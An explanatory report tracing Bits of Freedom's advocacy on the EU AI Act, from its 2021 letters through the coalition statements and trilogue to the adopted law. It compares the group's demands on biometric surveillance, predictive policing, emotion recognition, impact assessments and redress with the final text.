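# Bits of Freedom's advocacy on the EU AI Act, from the 2021 proposal to the adopted law

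## Bits of Freedom, the making of the AI Act, and where the organisation stepped in

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. In between, governments, members of the European Parliament, companies and campaign groups tried to change the text. One of the campaign groups, the Dutch digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom, wanted firmer bans than the Commission had proposed and more rights for people whom AI systems score, select or identify.

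Bits of Freedom works on privacy and freedom of communication through advocacy, public campaigns and court cases. According to its *Annual Report 2023* (2024), it had fourteen staff members and an income of €1,505,999 that year. A little under half of this income was general support from foundations, and about a quarter came from individual donors. The organisation accepts no money from governments. The annual report gives its founding year as 1999, but *AI regulation*, a 2023 interview with its legal policy advisor, Nadia Benaissa, by the global civil society alliance CIVICUS, gives 2000. Bits of Freedom's overview for supporters, *What's going on in Brussels?* (2022), lists four other EU laws that the organisation was following alongside the AI Act.

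### What the Commission proposed

The Commission sorted AI systems by risk. The Dutch foreign minister, Kaag (2021), in *Verordening betreffende Kunstmatige Intelligentie*, summarised the scheme for the Dutch parliament in four groups:

- Prohibited practices: certain forms of manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring, and live biometric identification by police in public places. The last of these bans came with exceptions.
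- High-risk systems, which may enter the market only if they meet requirements on data, human oversight, documentation, accuracy and security. The Commission listed uses in education, policing, asylum, public services, finance and recruitment, and added safety components of products that other EU rules already cover.
- Systems with a duty of openness, such as chatbots, deepfakes and emotion recognition. People should know that they are dealing with AI.
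- Everything else, for which the Commission foresaw only voluntary codes of conduct.

To get more protection, Bits of Freedom tried to move some uses of AI into stricter groups and to add duties within groups. It also objected that there were almost no rules for uses outside the high-risk list.

The distinction between provider and deployer also matters for almost every later argument. The provider is the company or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, in order to sell it or put it into service. The deployer is the company or authority that uses it. If a software firm builds a fraud-detection system and a city runs it on benefit claimants, the firm is the provider and the city is the deployer. The 2021 proposal confusingly called the deployer the "user", a term that does not cover the claimant. The Commission placed most duties on providers. Kaag already saw a difficulty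 for government, because it was unclear when a public body that builds a system for itself would count as a provider and take on the heavier duties.

### Who decided, and when

The Commission proposes EU laws, but the European Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states vote, have to agree on them. For the AI Act, the Council needed only a qualified majority, which means at least 55% of the states with at least 65% of the EU's population. No single government could pass or block the text.

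The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022, according to Slaughter and May's *In the global race to regulate AI*. The Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. *EP’s Amendments to the AI Act* (Pingen, 2023) describes how members lengthened the list of bans that day. Parliament, Council and Commission then negotiated a single text behind closed doors, in what is called a trilogue, and reached a political deal on 8 December 2023. The member states' ambassadors approved the resulting text on 2 February 2024, according to Verfassungsblog's *Examining the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The Parliament gave its final approval on 13 March 2024, according to its own *De wet op de artificiële intelligentie* (2024).

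Each of these steps left less room for change. Until December 2022 a government could still get a new idea into the Council's text, and until June 2023 a member of the European Parliament could still get one into Parliament's. After that, the negotiators mostly chose between the two texts or compromised between them. A demand that neither institution had taken up by the summer of 2023 was unlikely to succeed, however good the argument for it.

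These rules largely explain why a group of fourteen people worked on two fronts. In the Council, the Dutch government was the one Bits of Freedom could easily reach. It could write to the ministries in Dutch, point to Dutch scandals, and count on a national parliament that questions ministers about what they do in Brussels. But that government had only one of the 27 votes in the Council, and Dutch members held 29 of the 705 seats in the European Parliament. Most of the people who would decide the text answered to voters elsewhere, and groups in those countries were better placed to reach them.

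European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of which Bits of Freedom is a founding member, linked these groups. Members of a coalition can divide the drafting and produce a text with a hundred signatories. It is then hard to tell what any one member contributed, because a joint text does not show who wrote which line.

### First letters, to The Hague and to the Commission

Bits of Freedom first addressed its own government. In a three-page letter, Bits of Freedom's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Benaissa and her colleague Lotte Houwing offered three ministries points to use in "the Dutch response" to the proposal. These were the ministries of the Interior, of Justice and Security, and of Economic Affairs and Climate, which Kaag names as jointly responsible for the file. The letter exists in two versions, but it makes more sense to treat them as drafts of a single intervention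 than as separate letters. Both are dated 4 June 2021, although one file name points to 1 June, and the text is nearly the same. One version moves the call for unconditional bans to the front and sharpens some examples.

If "the Dutch response" meant the government's first formal assessment, the letter came too late to influence it. Kaag had sent that assessment to the House of Representatives on 31 May 2021, four days before the date on the letter and one day before the date in its file name.

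The cabinet welcomed the proposal but complained that its definitions were unclear, that its notion of AI was so broad it might cover nearly every algorithmic system, and that the Commission had probably underestimated the costs. It agreed that live biometric identification intruded very heavily on fundamental rights, but accepted that a limited number of exceptions might be necessary. Bits of Freedom wanted none. The two were even further apart on citizens' rights. Kaag observed that the proposal created no new rights for citizens and wrote that the cabinet understood this was not the regulation's purpose, though it wanted such rights in more specific laws. Bits of Freedom considered their absence one of the main defects of the text. Both seemed to find the wording of the bans vague, but the cabinet wanted to know which systems were banned, while Bits of Freedom thought that too few were.

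The assessment was a first position, though, and the cabinet said it could not yet judge several points. Council negotiations had barely begun, so the letter could still have an effect, but only through the instructions Dutch negotiators would receive over the next eighteen months.

Two months later, on 5 August 2021, Bits of Freedom sent a position paper, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), to the members of the European Commission. The paper, in English, follows the order of the June letter (bans, high-risk systems, transparency) and adds an argument about the scraping of online images. The Commission was perhaps the oddest of the organisation's addressees to ask for a rewrite, because it had already published its proposal and the power to amend now lay mainly with Parliament and Council. But it could still alter the proposal, and it would take part in the trilogue.

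### The coalition text of November 2021

The broadest intervention came on 30 November 2021, before either Parliament or Council had a position. EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021) presents a joint statement addressed to both institutions and to all member state governments. Statewatch's *Artificial Intelligence Act must put human rights first* reprints the full text and names Bits of Freedom as one of ten drafters. The others included Access Now, the Polish Panoptykon Foundation, Fair Trials and the European Disability Forum. EDRi reported itself and 119 others as signatories, Statewatch reported 115 in total, and a letter from allied groups a year later reported 123.

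The drafters set out nine goals, many with proposed changes to particular articles. The goals cover much more than Bits of Freedom had raised alone. They include accessibility for disabled people, energy use, technical standards and migration control, each of which matches the expertise of some member of the group. The drafters also argued that much of the risk in an AI system comes from how it is used, which a provider cannot fully foresee, so they wanted explicit duties for deployers.

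Bits of Freedom later counted among its successes the demand to ban predictive policing, the use of data to forecast who will commit crimes or where. Among its early texts, only the joint statement, which it drafted with others, includes this demand. The June letter, the August paper and the letter that Bits of Freedom sent to the Dutch parliament the following spring do not mention predictive policing.

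EDRi noted that the statement was a baseline and that some signatories held more specific or more extensive positions. A signature therefore shows only that an organisation found the demands acceptable. Being named as a drafter is better evidence of involvement, but it does not show who proposed what.

### The Dutch parliament and the Council vote

On 26 April 2022 Bits of Freedom wrote to the digital affairs committee of the Dutch House of Representatives, which had invited its views on AI. The letter, *schriftelijke inbreng kunstmatige intelligentie* (2022), covers transparency, legal protection and biometric surveillance. Bits of Freedom also announced an annex of ready-made amendments. Although the letter was addressed to Dutch politicians, the annex has an English title, "Amendments on users, transparency and redress", which suggests that the organisation had also written it for use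 in Brussels.

The House cannot amend an EU regulation, but it can press the ministers who negotiate one, and it did so in the following months. On 9 November 2022 the committee asked the government for an extensive explanation of the Council compromise (Tweede Kamer, *Verzoek om toelichting op de AI Act*, 2022). On 30 November, six days before the Council vote, it debated the matter with the responsible minister and state secretary (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een commissiedebat*, 2022).

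The answer to the committee's request shows how much the Dutch position had changed since May 2021. In *Geannoteerde agenda formele Telecomraad 6 december 2022*, economic affairs minister Adriaansens (2022) wrote that the cabinet had developed its position further and that the Council had adopted most of its points. She reported that, at the Netherlands' request, the Council text now obliged public authorities to register their use of high-risk AI, let people and organisations complain to a supervisor, and included fundamental rights in the risk analysis for high-risk systems. All three resemble demands in the coalition statement of a year earlier. But the cabinet had hardly changed its position on live biometric identification, and it accepted a ban with exceptions that each country would regulate by law.

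Adriaansens does not attribute the first group of changes to the letters. Where she gives an origin, it is either the governing parties' coalition agreement, for biometrics, or a series of motions from the House, one of which asked for a compulsory human rights assessment before authorities use algorithms to judge people. She does not mention Bits of Freedom in her account of the AI Act. The organisation may have helped to prompt the members who tabled such motions, which is how the national route is meant to work, but her letter is not evidence that it did.

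Allied groups also lobbied the Council that autumn. Amnesty International's *Ensure fundamental rights protections in the Council position on the AI Act* (2022), a letter to telecoms ministers dated 17 October 2022, has eleven signatories. They include EDRi but not Bits of Freedom, so the letter should be counted as the network's work rather than the organisation's own.

### 2023: from the Parliament to the last night of talks

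With the Council's text fixed, attention shifted to the European Parliament. On 19 April 2023, before Parliament's vote, the coalition published a statement through EDRi. *Civil society urges European Parliament to protect people's rights* (EDRi, 2023) lists Bits of Freedom among its fourteen drafters. Members could still table and adopt amendments, and this was the last time a new demand had a reasonable chance of entering one of the two negotiating texts. On 14 June, the day of the vote, Bits of Freedom published a post in Dutch on the AI Act, the EU's legislative process and "how we meddle in it".

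The task changed with the trilogue, and much of the July statement that Bits of Freedom helped draft was defensive. Bits of Freedom was one of thirteen drafters, and the statement, reprinted in Statewatch's *Civil society calls for rights to be prioritised in secret AI Act*, listed some 150 organisations. The coalition asked negotiators to reject the Council's exemption for national security, remove its exceptions for police and migration authorities, and drop an added step that would let companies argue that their systems were not high-risk. It also continued to ask for more than the Parliament had adopted. It wanted a ban on biometric identification from recordings without any exception, while the Parliament had left one for serious crimes with a judge's permission.

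By late November the coalition had narrowed its focus to the governments. Bits of Freedom and fourteen others signed Amnesty International's *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023), a letter sent to the Council's representatives on 29 November, a week before the trilogue session of 6 December. They concentrated on police, migration and national security, where the Council wanted the widest exceptions. When the session ran on, 70 organisations, including Bits of Freedom, and 34 individual experts sent Amnesty International's *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators* (2023) on 8 December. It lists no amendments. By then the signatories could only ask the negotiators to hold out, and the deal was reached the same day.

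Bits of Freedom also had many conversations about the Act, but few are documented. Benaissa told CIVICUS that the organisation had drafted amendments with other groups and talked to members of the European and Dutch parliaments. In its annual report, Bits of Freedom counted more than 100 advocacy meetings in Brussels and The Hague during 2023, but this covers all its subjects, with no separate figure for the AI Act. In The Hague it worked with Amnesty International Netherlands, Open State Foundation, Waag and others, and in Brussels it worked through EDRi. CIVICUS introduced the organisation as having taken part in the negotiations on the Act, which is true only in a loose sense because campaign groups were not parties to the trilogue.

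## Demands for bans: manipulation, social scoring, biometric surveillance and predictive policing

In June 2021 Bits of Freedom told the Dutch ministries that the bans in Article 5 of the Commission's proposal were not real bans, because they were worded too narrowly and had too many exceptions. It wanted them to apply without conditions or exceptions. By 2024 the article had grown from four points to eight, but nearly all of them have a condition or an exception.

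### Manipulation and social scoring

The first two bans in the Commission's draft covered subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's age or disability. Both applied only if the system distorted someone's behaviour in a way that caused, or was likely to cause, physical or psychological harm. Bits of Freedom objected that this condition treated manipulation as harmless in itself. It also worried that the people harmed would have to prove it. If a gambling app targeted someone at weak moments, that person would have to show what the app did and how it harmed them, while the company held the data. In August Bits of Freedom called it "extremely difficult if not impossible" for individuals to gather such evidence.

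That argument applies better to private claimants than to regulators, because the supervisory authorities that enforce Article 5 can demand documents that a user of the app will never see. Some threshold also seems hard to avoid, since ordinary advertising tries to change behaviour too.

The Parliament and the Council both widened the two bans but kept a harm condition. The Parliament added deceptive and purposefully manipulative techniques, and both institutions added people's social or economic situation to the list of vulnerabilities. The final text, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes these additions. A claimant no longer has to prove that the maker intended to distort behaviour, because the effect is enough. But the harm must now be "significant", and under the manipulation ban the technique must also have led people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.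 Bits of Freedom therefore gained little on the burden of proof. Nobody yet knows how heavy that burden is in practice. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that no authority had announced any enforcement a year after the bans took effect in February 2025.

Bits of Freedom had somewhat more success on social scoring. The Commission's proposed ban applied only to public authorities, as ALLAI's *AIA in-depth #2*, an analysis from the Netherlands, points out. It would have stopped them from rating people's trustworthiness by their behaviour or personality if the score led to unfavourable treatment that was disproportionate or in an unrelated context. Bits of Freedom thought such scoring had no place in a free society, whether a government or a company set the norm. The final ban also covers companies. The Council of the European Union added them in a draft in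 November 2021 and kept them in its position of December 2022, as SCL's *Council of the EU adopts position on Artificial Intelligence Act* reports. The Parliament also dropped the limit to public authorities, so the two never really disagreed on this point. The two conditions about treatment survived, however, so a company may still score its customers if the consequences are proportionate and stay within the original context.

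### Four objections to the biometric ban

Both of the organisation's 2021 texts give more room to biometric surveillance than to any other practice. The Commission's ban on live identification by police had exceptions for finding victims, preventing serious threats and tracing suspects. In its August paper Bits of Freedom raised four objections:

1. The ban covered only identification. It left out systems that recognise other human features, and systems that single a person out without establishing who they are.
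2. It covered only real-time use, so police could run the same software on recordings without the restrictions that applied to live use.
3. It covered only law enforcement, although companies also use these systems.
4. It left out online spaces, so companies could go on collecting ("scraping") pictures from social media to build commercial databases.

The fourth point in the June letter was instead about the draft's definition of remote identification, which described a search in which the user does not know beforehand whether the person will be present. Bits of Freedom feared that police could exploit this loose wording. The final definition drops the condition about the user's prior knowledge.

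The second objection turned out to matter most. In June, Bits of Freedom argued that the gap between real-time and later use could be anything from a month to a millisecond. The Act counts identification after "limited short delays" as real-time, but that does not cover a delay of a month. Bits of Freedom made a better argument in its April 2022 letter to the Dutch parliament. Live recognition needs cameras connected to software that compares faces on the spot. Later ("post") identification needs only stored images, so Bits of Freedom wrote that it turns every ordinary camera into a potential face recognition camera. This immediately increases the number of usable images, which police can search and link to each other.

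This seems right about scale, but it is less clear that it justifies a complete ban. A live search affects everyone who walks past before a court can review the result, while a search of recordings can wait for a judge's approval and start from a particular crime. The argument therefore supports strict limits on searching recordings at least as well as it supports a ban.

### The Commission's reply to the Dutch Senate

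At the end of 2021 the Dutch Senate put similar concerns to the Commission. Bits of Freedom's *The European Commission does not sufficiently understand the need*, published in February 2022, describes the reply. The Commission still wanted to ban only real-time identification by police. It pointed out that European privacy law already prohibits the use of biometric data in principle but is less strict for police, and that only some countries had set out those rules in national law. The AI Act, it said, would apply the same rules to police across the EU.

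Bits of Freedom conceded that this had some merit, but objected more to the benefits the Commission listed next. The Commission suggested that emotion recognition might help blind and neurodivergent people, and that biometric systems might warn drivers who are falling asleep or check the age of children who play games. Bits of Freedom answered that such systems make many errors, recognise people of colour poorly, and rest on the mistaken idea that everyone expresses emotions in the same way. It added that police could use recordings to reconstruct where someone had been, and with whom, over months or years, which would especially expose whistle-blowers and journalists' sources.

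The two sides were partly arguing about different things. A drowsiness alarm in a car has little to do with police searching a crowd, and its usefulness is no reason to allow the search. Likewise, the weak science behind emotion recognition has little bearing on whether face recognition can find a wanted person.

In May 2022 Bits of Freedom could cite a more authoritative ally, the European Data Protection Board, in which the national privacy regulators work together. The board had adopted guidelines on police use of face recognition. Bits of Freedom's *Toezichthouders wijzen de weg naar een breder verbod op gezichtsherkenning* quotes the board's view that remote identification in public "does not have a place in a democratic society". The board did not consider later identification necessarily less intrusive than live use. It also wanted to prohibit sorting people by ethnicity, gender or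 political or sexual orientation, inferring emotions, and police use of databases filled by mass scraping. Bits of Freedom presented the board's position as a direction for lawmakers, who remained free to ignore it. The board's list looks much like the one the Parliament adopted a year later.

### The Parliament's bans and the governments' case

EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023) describes five biometric bans in the Parliament's position of June 2023. One covered live identification in public, by companies as well as police, without exception. Another covered identification after the fact, but police could still use it with a judge's permission. The other three covered categorisation by sensitive characteristics, emotion recognition in four sectors, and scraping to build face databases.

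This met most of the August objections but did not fully meet the first. Patrick Breyer's *Historic vote* (2023) reports that members rejected, by 306 votes to 277, an amendment against automated behavioural surveillance, in which software looks for suspicious conduct rather than known faces. Breyer, a Pirate Party member, had supported the amendment. The centre-right European People's Party failed to weaken the bans on face recognition. EDRi put the majorities on the biometric votes at between 38 and 94 members, so the Parliament entered the trilogue with a real but not overwhelming mandate.

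The governments' December 2022 position went the other way. It would have allowed live identification of people who refuse to identify themselves or cannot prove who they are, the German news site heise online reported, and it did not count prisons and border control areas as public space. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note its presidency wrote for that October's trilogue, offers a package with fewer of the Parliament's new bans, narrower exceptions for live identification, and more supervision.

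Exceptions could help police when they have little time, such as when someone has abducted a child or is about to attack a station, because cameras that recognise one face may find a person whom officers would miss. Supporters could argue that a closed list of crimes, a judge's permission and limits on time and place keep such a search proportionate. The case for searching recordings is stronger, because comparing footage with pictures of known people is ordinary detective work. The presidency also called categorisation and predictive policing important tools for the police.

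Breyer replied that the system has to scan everyone to look for even one person, and that the courts are always looking for many people. A judge can limit the search to a shorter time or a single square, but the system still has to scan everyone there. EDRi added that police could use the Commission's exceptions to justify near-permanent cameras. It named Austria and Germany as governments that openly disagreed with the Council's position.

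During the last round of talks, the Council proposed a text that Henning published in full in *The Member States' Wish List*. It would not have banned retrospective biometric identification or required a judge's approval for it, only that the authorities be notified. It would also have let police sort people by race, religion or political opinion where the characteristic was directly linked to a specific crime or threat.

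### What the final law allows

On live identification the governments kept all three exceptions, in most respects narrower than the Commission had drafted them.

| Permitted purpose | 2021 proposal | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Finding victims | Potential victims of any crime, including missing children | Victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and missing persons |
| Preventing threats | A specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack | The same threat to life or safety, or a "genuine and present or genuine and foreseeable" terrorist threat |
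| Tracing suspects | 32 types of offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years | 16 types of offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years |

In 2021, Bits of Freedom criticised the phrase "potential" victims as vague, and the adopted law omits the word "potential". Police may use a live system only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person. They must first complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and get permission from a court or an independent authority, though in urgent cases they may request permission up to 24 hours after starting. Live use also requires a national law that allows it. Member states can decline to pass such a law or pass a stricter one, so national organisations such as Bits of Freedom can still argue for either option in their own countries.

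The ban does not cover companies. For them the Act leaves the matter to general privacy law, so the third objection failed.

The Act does not list later identification among its prohibited practices. Article 26(10) sets conditions for it, as part of the duties for deployers of high-risk systems, and these apply only from 2 December 2027. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, police searching for a particular suspect or convicted person must ask a court or administrative authority for permission beforehand or within 48 hours. They need no permission for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" based on objective facts linked to the offence. The presidency's October note had suggested almost the same exemption. The Act forbids untargeted use without any link to a crime, a threat of one, a criminal proceeding or a missing person.

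This is more than the Council offered in December, but much less than the Parliament wanted and less than the negotiators first agreed. *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance*, a statement by the European campaign coalition Reclaim Your Face, reports that the deal of 8 December restricted later identification to serious cross-border crimes. Governments, reportedly led by France, had this limit deleted in the "technical" talks that followed.

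The fourth objection had the best result. Article 5 now bans AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of the internet or camera footage. Bits of Freedom had asked for a ban on scraping in August 2021, when the proposal contained no such ban. It probably helped that the governments' delegations had told the presidency by October 2023 that they were open to the idea. The ban is narrower than the demand. "Publicly accessible space" still means a physical place, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The ban also targets the tools that build a database, and it is less clear that it stops police from searching one built by someone else.

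The Act bans biometric categorisation systems that infer race, political opinions, religion, sexual orientation and a few other traits. It exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired datasets and "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Reclaim Your Face concluded that police could keep sorting people in camera footage by skin colour.

### The Marechaussee and the climate protesters

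In 2023 the Marechaussee, the Dutch military police force that also guards borders and airports, used face recognition to identify climate protesters. The Act was not yet law, but the case is useful for comparing how its successive versions would have applied, assuming that officers recorded a protest and later checked the faces against a database.

The ban in the 2021 proposal would not have applied, because the search was not live. The software would have counted as high-risk, but the requirements would have fallen mainly on its provider, and the officers would not have needed a judge's approval.

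The Parliament's text would almost certainly have prohibited the search. It allowed police to identify people from recordings only with a judge's permission and only for offences of the kind listed in Article 83 of the EU treaty, such as terrorism and human trafficking. Those offences do not include blocking a road or entering an airfield.

Under the final law, police may use the software to identify someone whom the recordings show committing an offence, even a minor one, and they do not need permission for that first identification. The Act forbids searches meant only to find out who attended a lawful demonstration, because they have no link to a crime, unless police can point to a "genuine and foreseeable" threat of an offence. That may not be difficult when the protests often involve civil disobedience. Live scanning of the same crowd would be illegal in nearly every case, because minor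 protest offences are not among the sixteen listed offences.

The limit to serious cross-border crimes would have protected these protesters if it had survived the weeks after 8 December. Even the full ban that Bits of Freedom wanted might not have applied if officers photographed people in custody and ran those pictures through the software. That might not count as "remote" identification, a term the Act reserves for identification without a person's active involvement.

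### Predictive policing

The Commission classified software that assesses a person's risk of offending as high-risk but did not prohibit it. The coalition with which Bits of Freedom drafted joint statements wanted a ban. The Parliament adopted a broad one, covering risk assessments of individuals and groups and predictions of criminal and administrative offences.

The governments wanted to prohibit much less. Their December text would have let police make predictions about people, but not place someone under criminal investigation solely because of a prediction, without reasonable suspicion and without meaningful human assessment. The final law goes further by banning the risk assessment itself, but only if it rests "solely" on profiling or on someone's personality traits and characteristics. It also exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective and verifiable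 facts about a crime.

Police may not score how likely a teenager is to become a burglar from age, address and family alone. If a witness has already placed the teenager at a burglary, police may use software to help assess the teenager's involvement. Because of the word "solely", many cases fall between these two, such as when an officer adds one weak piece of other information to the score.

The ban does not cover place-based prediction. A system that marks streets where burglaries are likely assesses no individual, although the people who live there may notice more patrols and checks. In a joint letter to the Council in November 2023, before the deal, Bits of Freedom, Amnesty International and other groups warned that partial bans were likely to "legitimise rather than limit" such practices. For predictions about people, that warning may be too pessimistic, since the 2021 proposal would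 have permitted all of them under high-risk rules.

### Emotion recognition

The Commission had proposed classifying lie detectors and similar tools in policing and migration as high-risk, but for most other emotion recognition it required only that people be told about it. The Parliament voted to ban the use of emotion recognition by police, border authorities, employers and schools. EDRi welcomed this but found it incoherent to allow the technology elsewhere, given how weak its scientific basis is.

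In October 2023 the Council presidency suggested as a compromise either a ban on specific uses in all four sectors or a ban for work and education only. The second option became law, in nearly the same words as the Council's December text. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. This exception allows for the drowsiness alarms that the Commission had mentioned to the Dutch Senate.

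Amnesty International's *EU AI Act Trilogues* called this option "a bizarre limitation" while it was still under discussion. It is hard to find a principle behind it. If software cannot reliably read emotions from a face, its errors harm an asylum seeker or a suspect at least as much as they harm an employee. The presidency's note gives no reason for treating these groups differently beyond the need for a compromise with the governments. Police and border guards may still use such systems under the high-risk rules.

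## Demands for safeguards: transparency, impact assessments, redress, and the exemptions for police and migration authorities

Bits of Freedom wanted rules rather than a ban for most of the AI systems that governments and companies use to judge people. These rules would let people find out what a system had done to them and contest it. In its June 2021 letter to the Dutch ministries, Bits of Freedom made two criticisms of the proposal on this point.

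Bits of Freedom argued that rules aimed almost entirely at high-risk systems would leave blind spots. It expected that some uses outside the Commission's high-risk list would seriously affect people, and it pointed out that systems classed as low or medium risk still carry risks. It asked for mandatory measures for these systems too, but did not specify any.

Bits of Freedom got little of what it asked for. Apart from disclosure duties for systems such as chatbots and deepfakes, the main rule that applies at every risk level is Article 4, on "AI literacy". In *Grondrechtenbescherming in de AI-verordening* (2025), the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) took this to mean that staff must be able to see how their particular system can affect people's rights. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since weakened the article, so organisations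 must take measures to support literacy but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a given level.

The other criticism concerned Article 13, which required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret" their output. Bits of Freedom argued that organisations can only account for their decisions if they can check whether the output is correct and lawful. Suppose a system gives a benefit claim a risk score of 87 out of 100. An official who has read the manual can tell that the claim resembles earlier claims that contained errors, but not whether the system used the wrong income figure or counted the claimant's nationality against them. The claimant would know even less, because the proposal gave people no insight into how such a system worked. Bits of Freedom wrote that organisations should not use AI in decisions that affect people's lives if the law could not secure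 proper checks.

Article 13 still uses the word "interpret". Providers must now give more information about accuracy and, where applicable, about how the system can help explain its output, but deployers have no general duty to verify each result.

### Who decides what is high-risk

Under the proposal, a system was high-risk if its intended use was on the list. Article 6(3) of the final Act exempts a listed system from this classification if it poses no significant risk of harm and performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already finished, detects deviations from earlier decisions without replacing human review, or prepares for an assessment.

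There is a reasonable case for exempting some systems, since software that only sorts incoming job applications into folders does not need the same controls as software that ranks the applicants. But providers judge for themselves whether their systems are exempt, and they save money if they conclude that they are. In April 2023 the coalition asked the Parliament for a classification process with no such loophole. AlgorithmWatch's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), a joint analysis released after the Parliament's final vote, blamed heavy industry lobbying for the loophole. Bits of Freedom's Nadia Benaissa was one of its eleven contributors.

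Two rules limit the exemption. A listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, and this rule covers most software that scores individuals. Providers must also register the systems they exempt. Originally they had to include a short summary of their reasons, but the European Union deleted that requirement in 2026 to reduce paperwork. Outsiders can now see which of the four conditions a provider relies on, but not why it thinks the condition applies. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

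### Why existing law was not enough

In April 2022 Bits of Freedom gave the Dutch parliament a fuller argument about redress. It said the proposal contained no remedy for affected people, who would have to rely on existing European and national law. They would have to prove what had gone wrong, even though it is not always possible to follow how an AI system reaches its output and the proposal gave them no right to information about it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) offers remedies only where personal data is processed, and an organisation can build a profile without such data.

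For example, a city might study anonymous statistics, find that households with irregular working hours make more mistakes in their benefit claims, and draw up a profile of a "risky" household. The GDPR does not apply at this stage because the statistics identify nobody. It applies once the city matches the profile to a named parent. The parent can then ask which data the city holds about her, but she would learn most from the city's choice of characteristics, which it made before the GDPR applied.

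The gap is probably narrower than the letter suggests, because developers often train such models on old case files, which contain personal data unless someone has properly anonymised them. A better argument for new rights is that the GDPR's special protection against automated decisions covers only those made solely by automated means, so an organisation may avoid it by having an official take the final decision. The Act leaves those older rights unchanged. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Verordening artificiële intelligentie* (2024), the Dutch text of the Act, people keep every remedy they already have under data protection, consumer and equality law.

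Equality law can also ease the burden of proof. Bits of Freedom's *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023) describes the case of Robin Pocornie, a student in Amsterdam whose university made her use exam software that often failed to detect her face. She sat exams with a bright light shining on her. At the end of 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that she had shown enough for a presumption of discrimination, so the university had to prove otherwise. The ruling left open whether the software had discriminated. Pocornie could see the software failing, but someone with a secret risk score may not know there is anything to complain about.

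The published copy of the April 2022 letter does not include its annex of amendments on transparency and redress. The closest public counterpart may be a set of coalition amendments on "rights and redress" that EDRi put online in May 2022, but although the subject is similar, the texts may not be the same.

### From a Dutch election pact to Article 27

The demand for mandatory impact assessments predates the Commission's proposal. Before the Dutch elections of March 2021, Bits of Freedom, Amnesty International and others persuaded nine governing and opposition parties to sign a pact calling for supervision of algorithms and mandatory human rights impact assessments. Bits of Freedom reports that both ended up in the coalition agreement. A parliamentary motion that minister Adriaansens cited in 2022 also called for compulsory assessments.

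Bits of Freedom did not ask for impact assessments in either of its letters to The Hague about the AI Act. At the European level, the coalition made this demand. In its November 2021 statement, it included an assessment among the duties it wanted deployers to have. In its April 2023 statement, which ARTICLE 19's *European Parliament* reproduces, it asked that deployers carry out and publish an assessment before each deployment of a high-risk system, and that they involve civil society and affected people.

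The Parliament adopted much of this in June 2023. Its text covered public and private deployers of nearly all listed high-risk systems. Deployers would have had to plan how to reduce the harms they found, and could not have used the system without such a plan. They would also have had to consult affected groups, though smaller companies were exempt from this.

Article 27 keeps the assessment but requires it only of public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary employer that uses AI to select staff does not have to make one. The assessment must describe how and how often the organisation will use the system, whom the system may affect, what harm it may cause, how people will supervise it, and what the organisation will do if the harm occurs. The organisation must send the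 results to the supervisory authority.

The coalition counted the assessment as a success but doubted its value. AlgorithmWatch objected that deployers have no duty to judge whether the risks are acceptable or to prevent them where possible, and that late in the process negotiators had removed the duty to involve outsiders. This is a fair reading of Article 27, but other laws still apply. If a tax office writes down that its model disadvantages foreign parents and then uses it anyway, it has produced evidence against itself under equality law. That evidence helps only if someone outside the office can read the document, and the public register contains only a summary.

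The assessment could also become routine. The 2026 amendments let deployers copy in parts of their data protection assessment, and they keep the plan for a standard questionnaire, possibly with an automated tool. This avoids duplicate work, but the College voor de Rechten van de Mens warns that no general checklist can cover fundamental rights, because the effects depend on the system and the people concerned.

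### Notice, explanation and complaint

The remaining demands were about what affected people and the public could find out and do. The table compares the proposal, the coalition's April 2023 demands and the adopted law.

| | 2021 proposal | Coalition's demand | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Only for certain systems, such as chatbots and emotion recognition | For everyone whom an AI system affects | For people about whom a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions (Article 26(11)) |
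| Explanation | None | A right to seek information about AI-assisted decisions | The system's role and the main elements of the decision (Article 86) |
| Complaint | None | To a national authority | To a market surveillance authority (Article 85) |
| Public register | Providers of listed high-risk systems | Also all deployers of high-risk systems, and of any AI in the public sphere | Providers, and deployers that are public authorities (Articles 49 and 71) |

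The right to an explanation is the most useful of these for an individual. It applies to decisions based on the output of a listed high-risk system, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right also applies when an official takes the final decision, which closes part of the gap in the GDPR. But the deployer does not have to hand over the model or the data, so the person may learn the main reasons without being able to verify them. The Parliament's version had included the related input data. Social Europe's *European Parliament on AI Act* (2023), by two EDRi staff members, says the Parliament had also voted down a right to an explanation covering all AI systems, not just high-risk ones.

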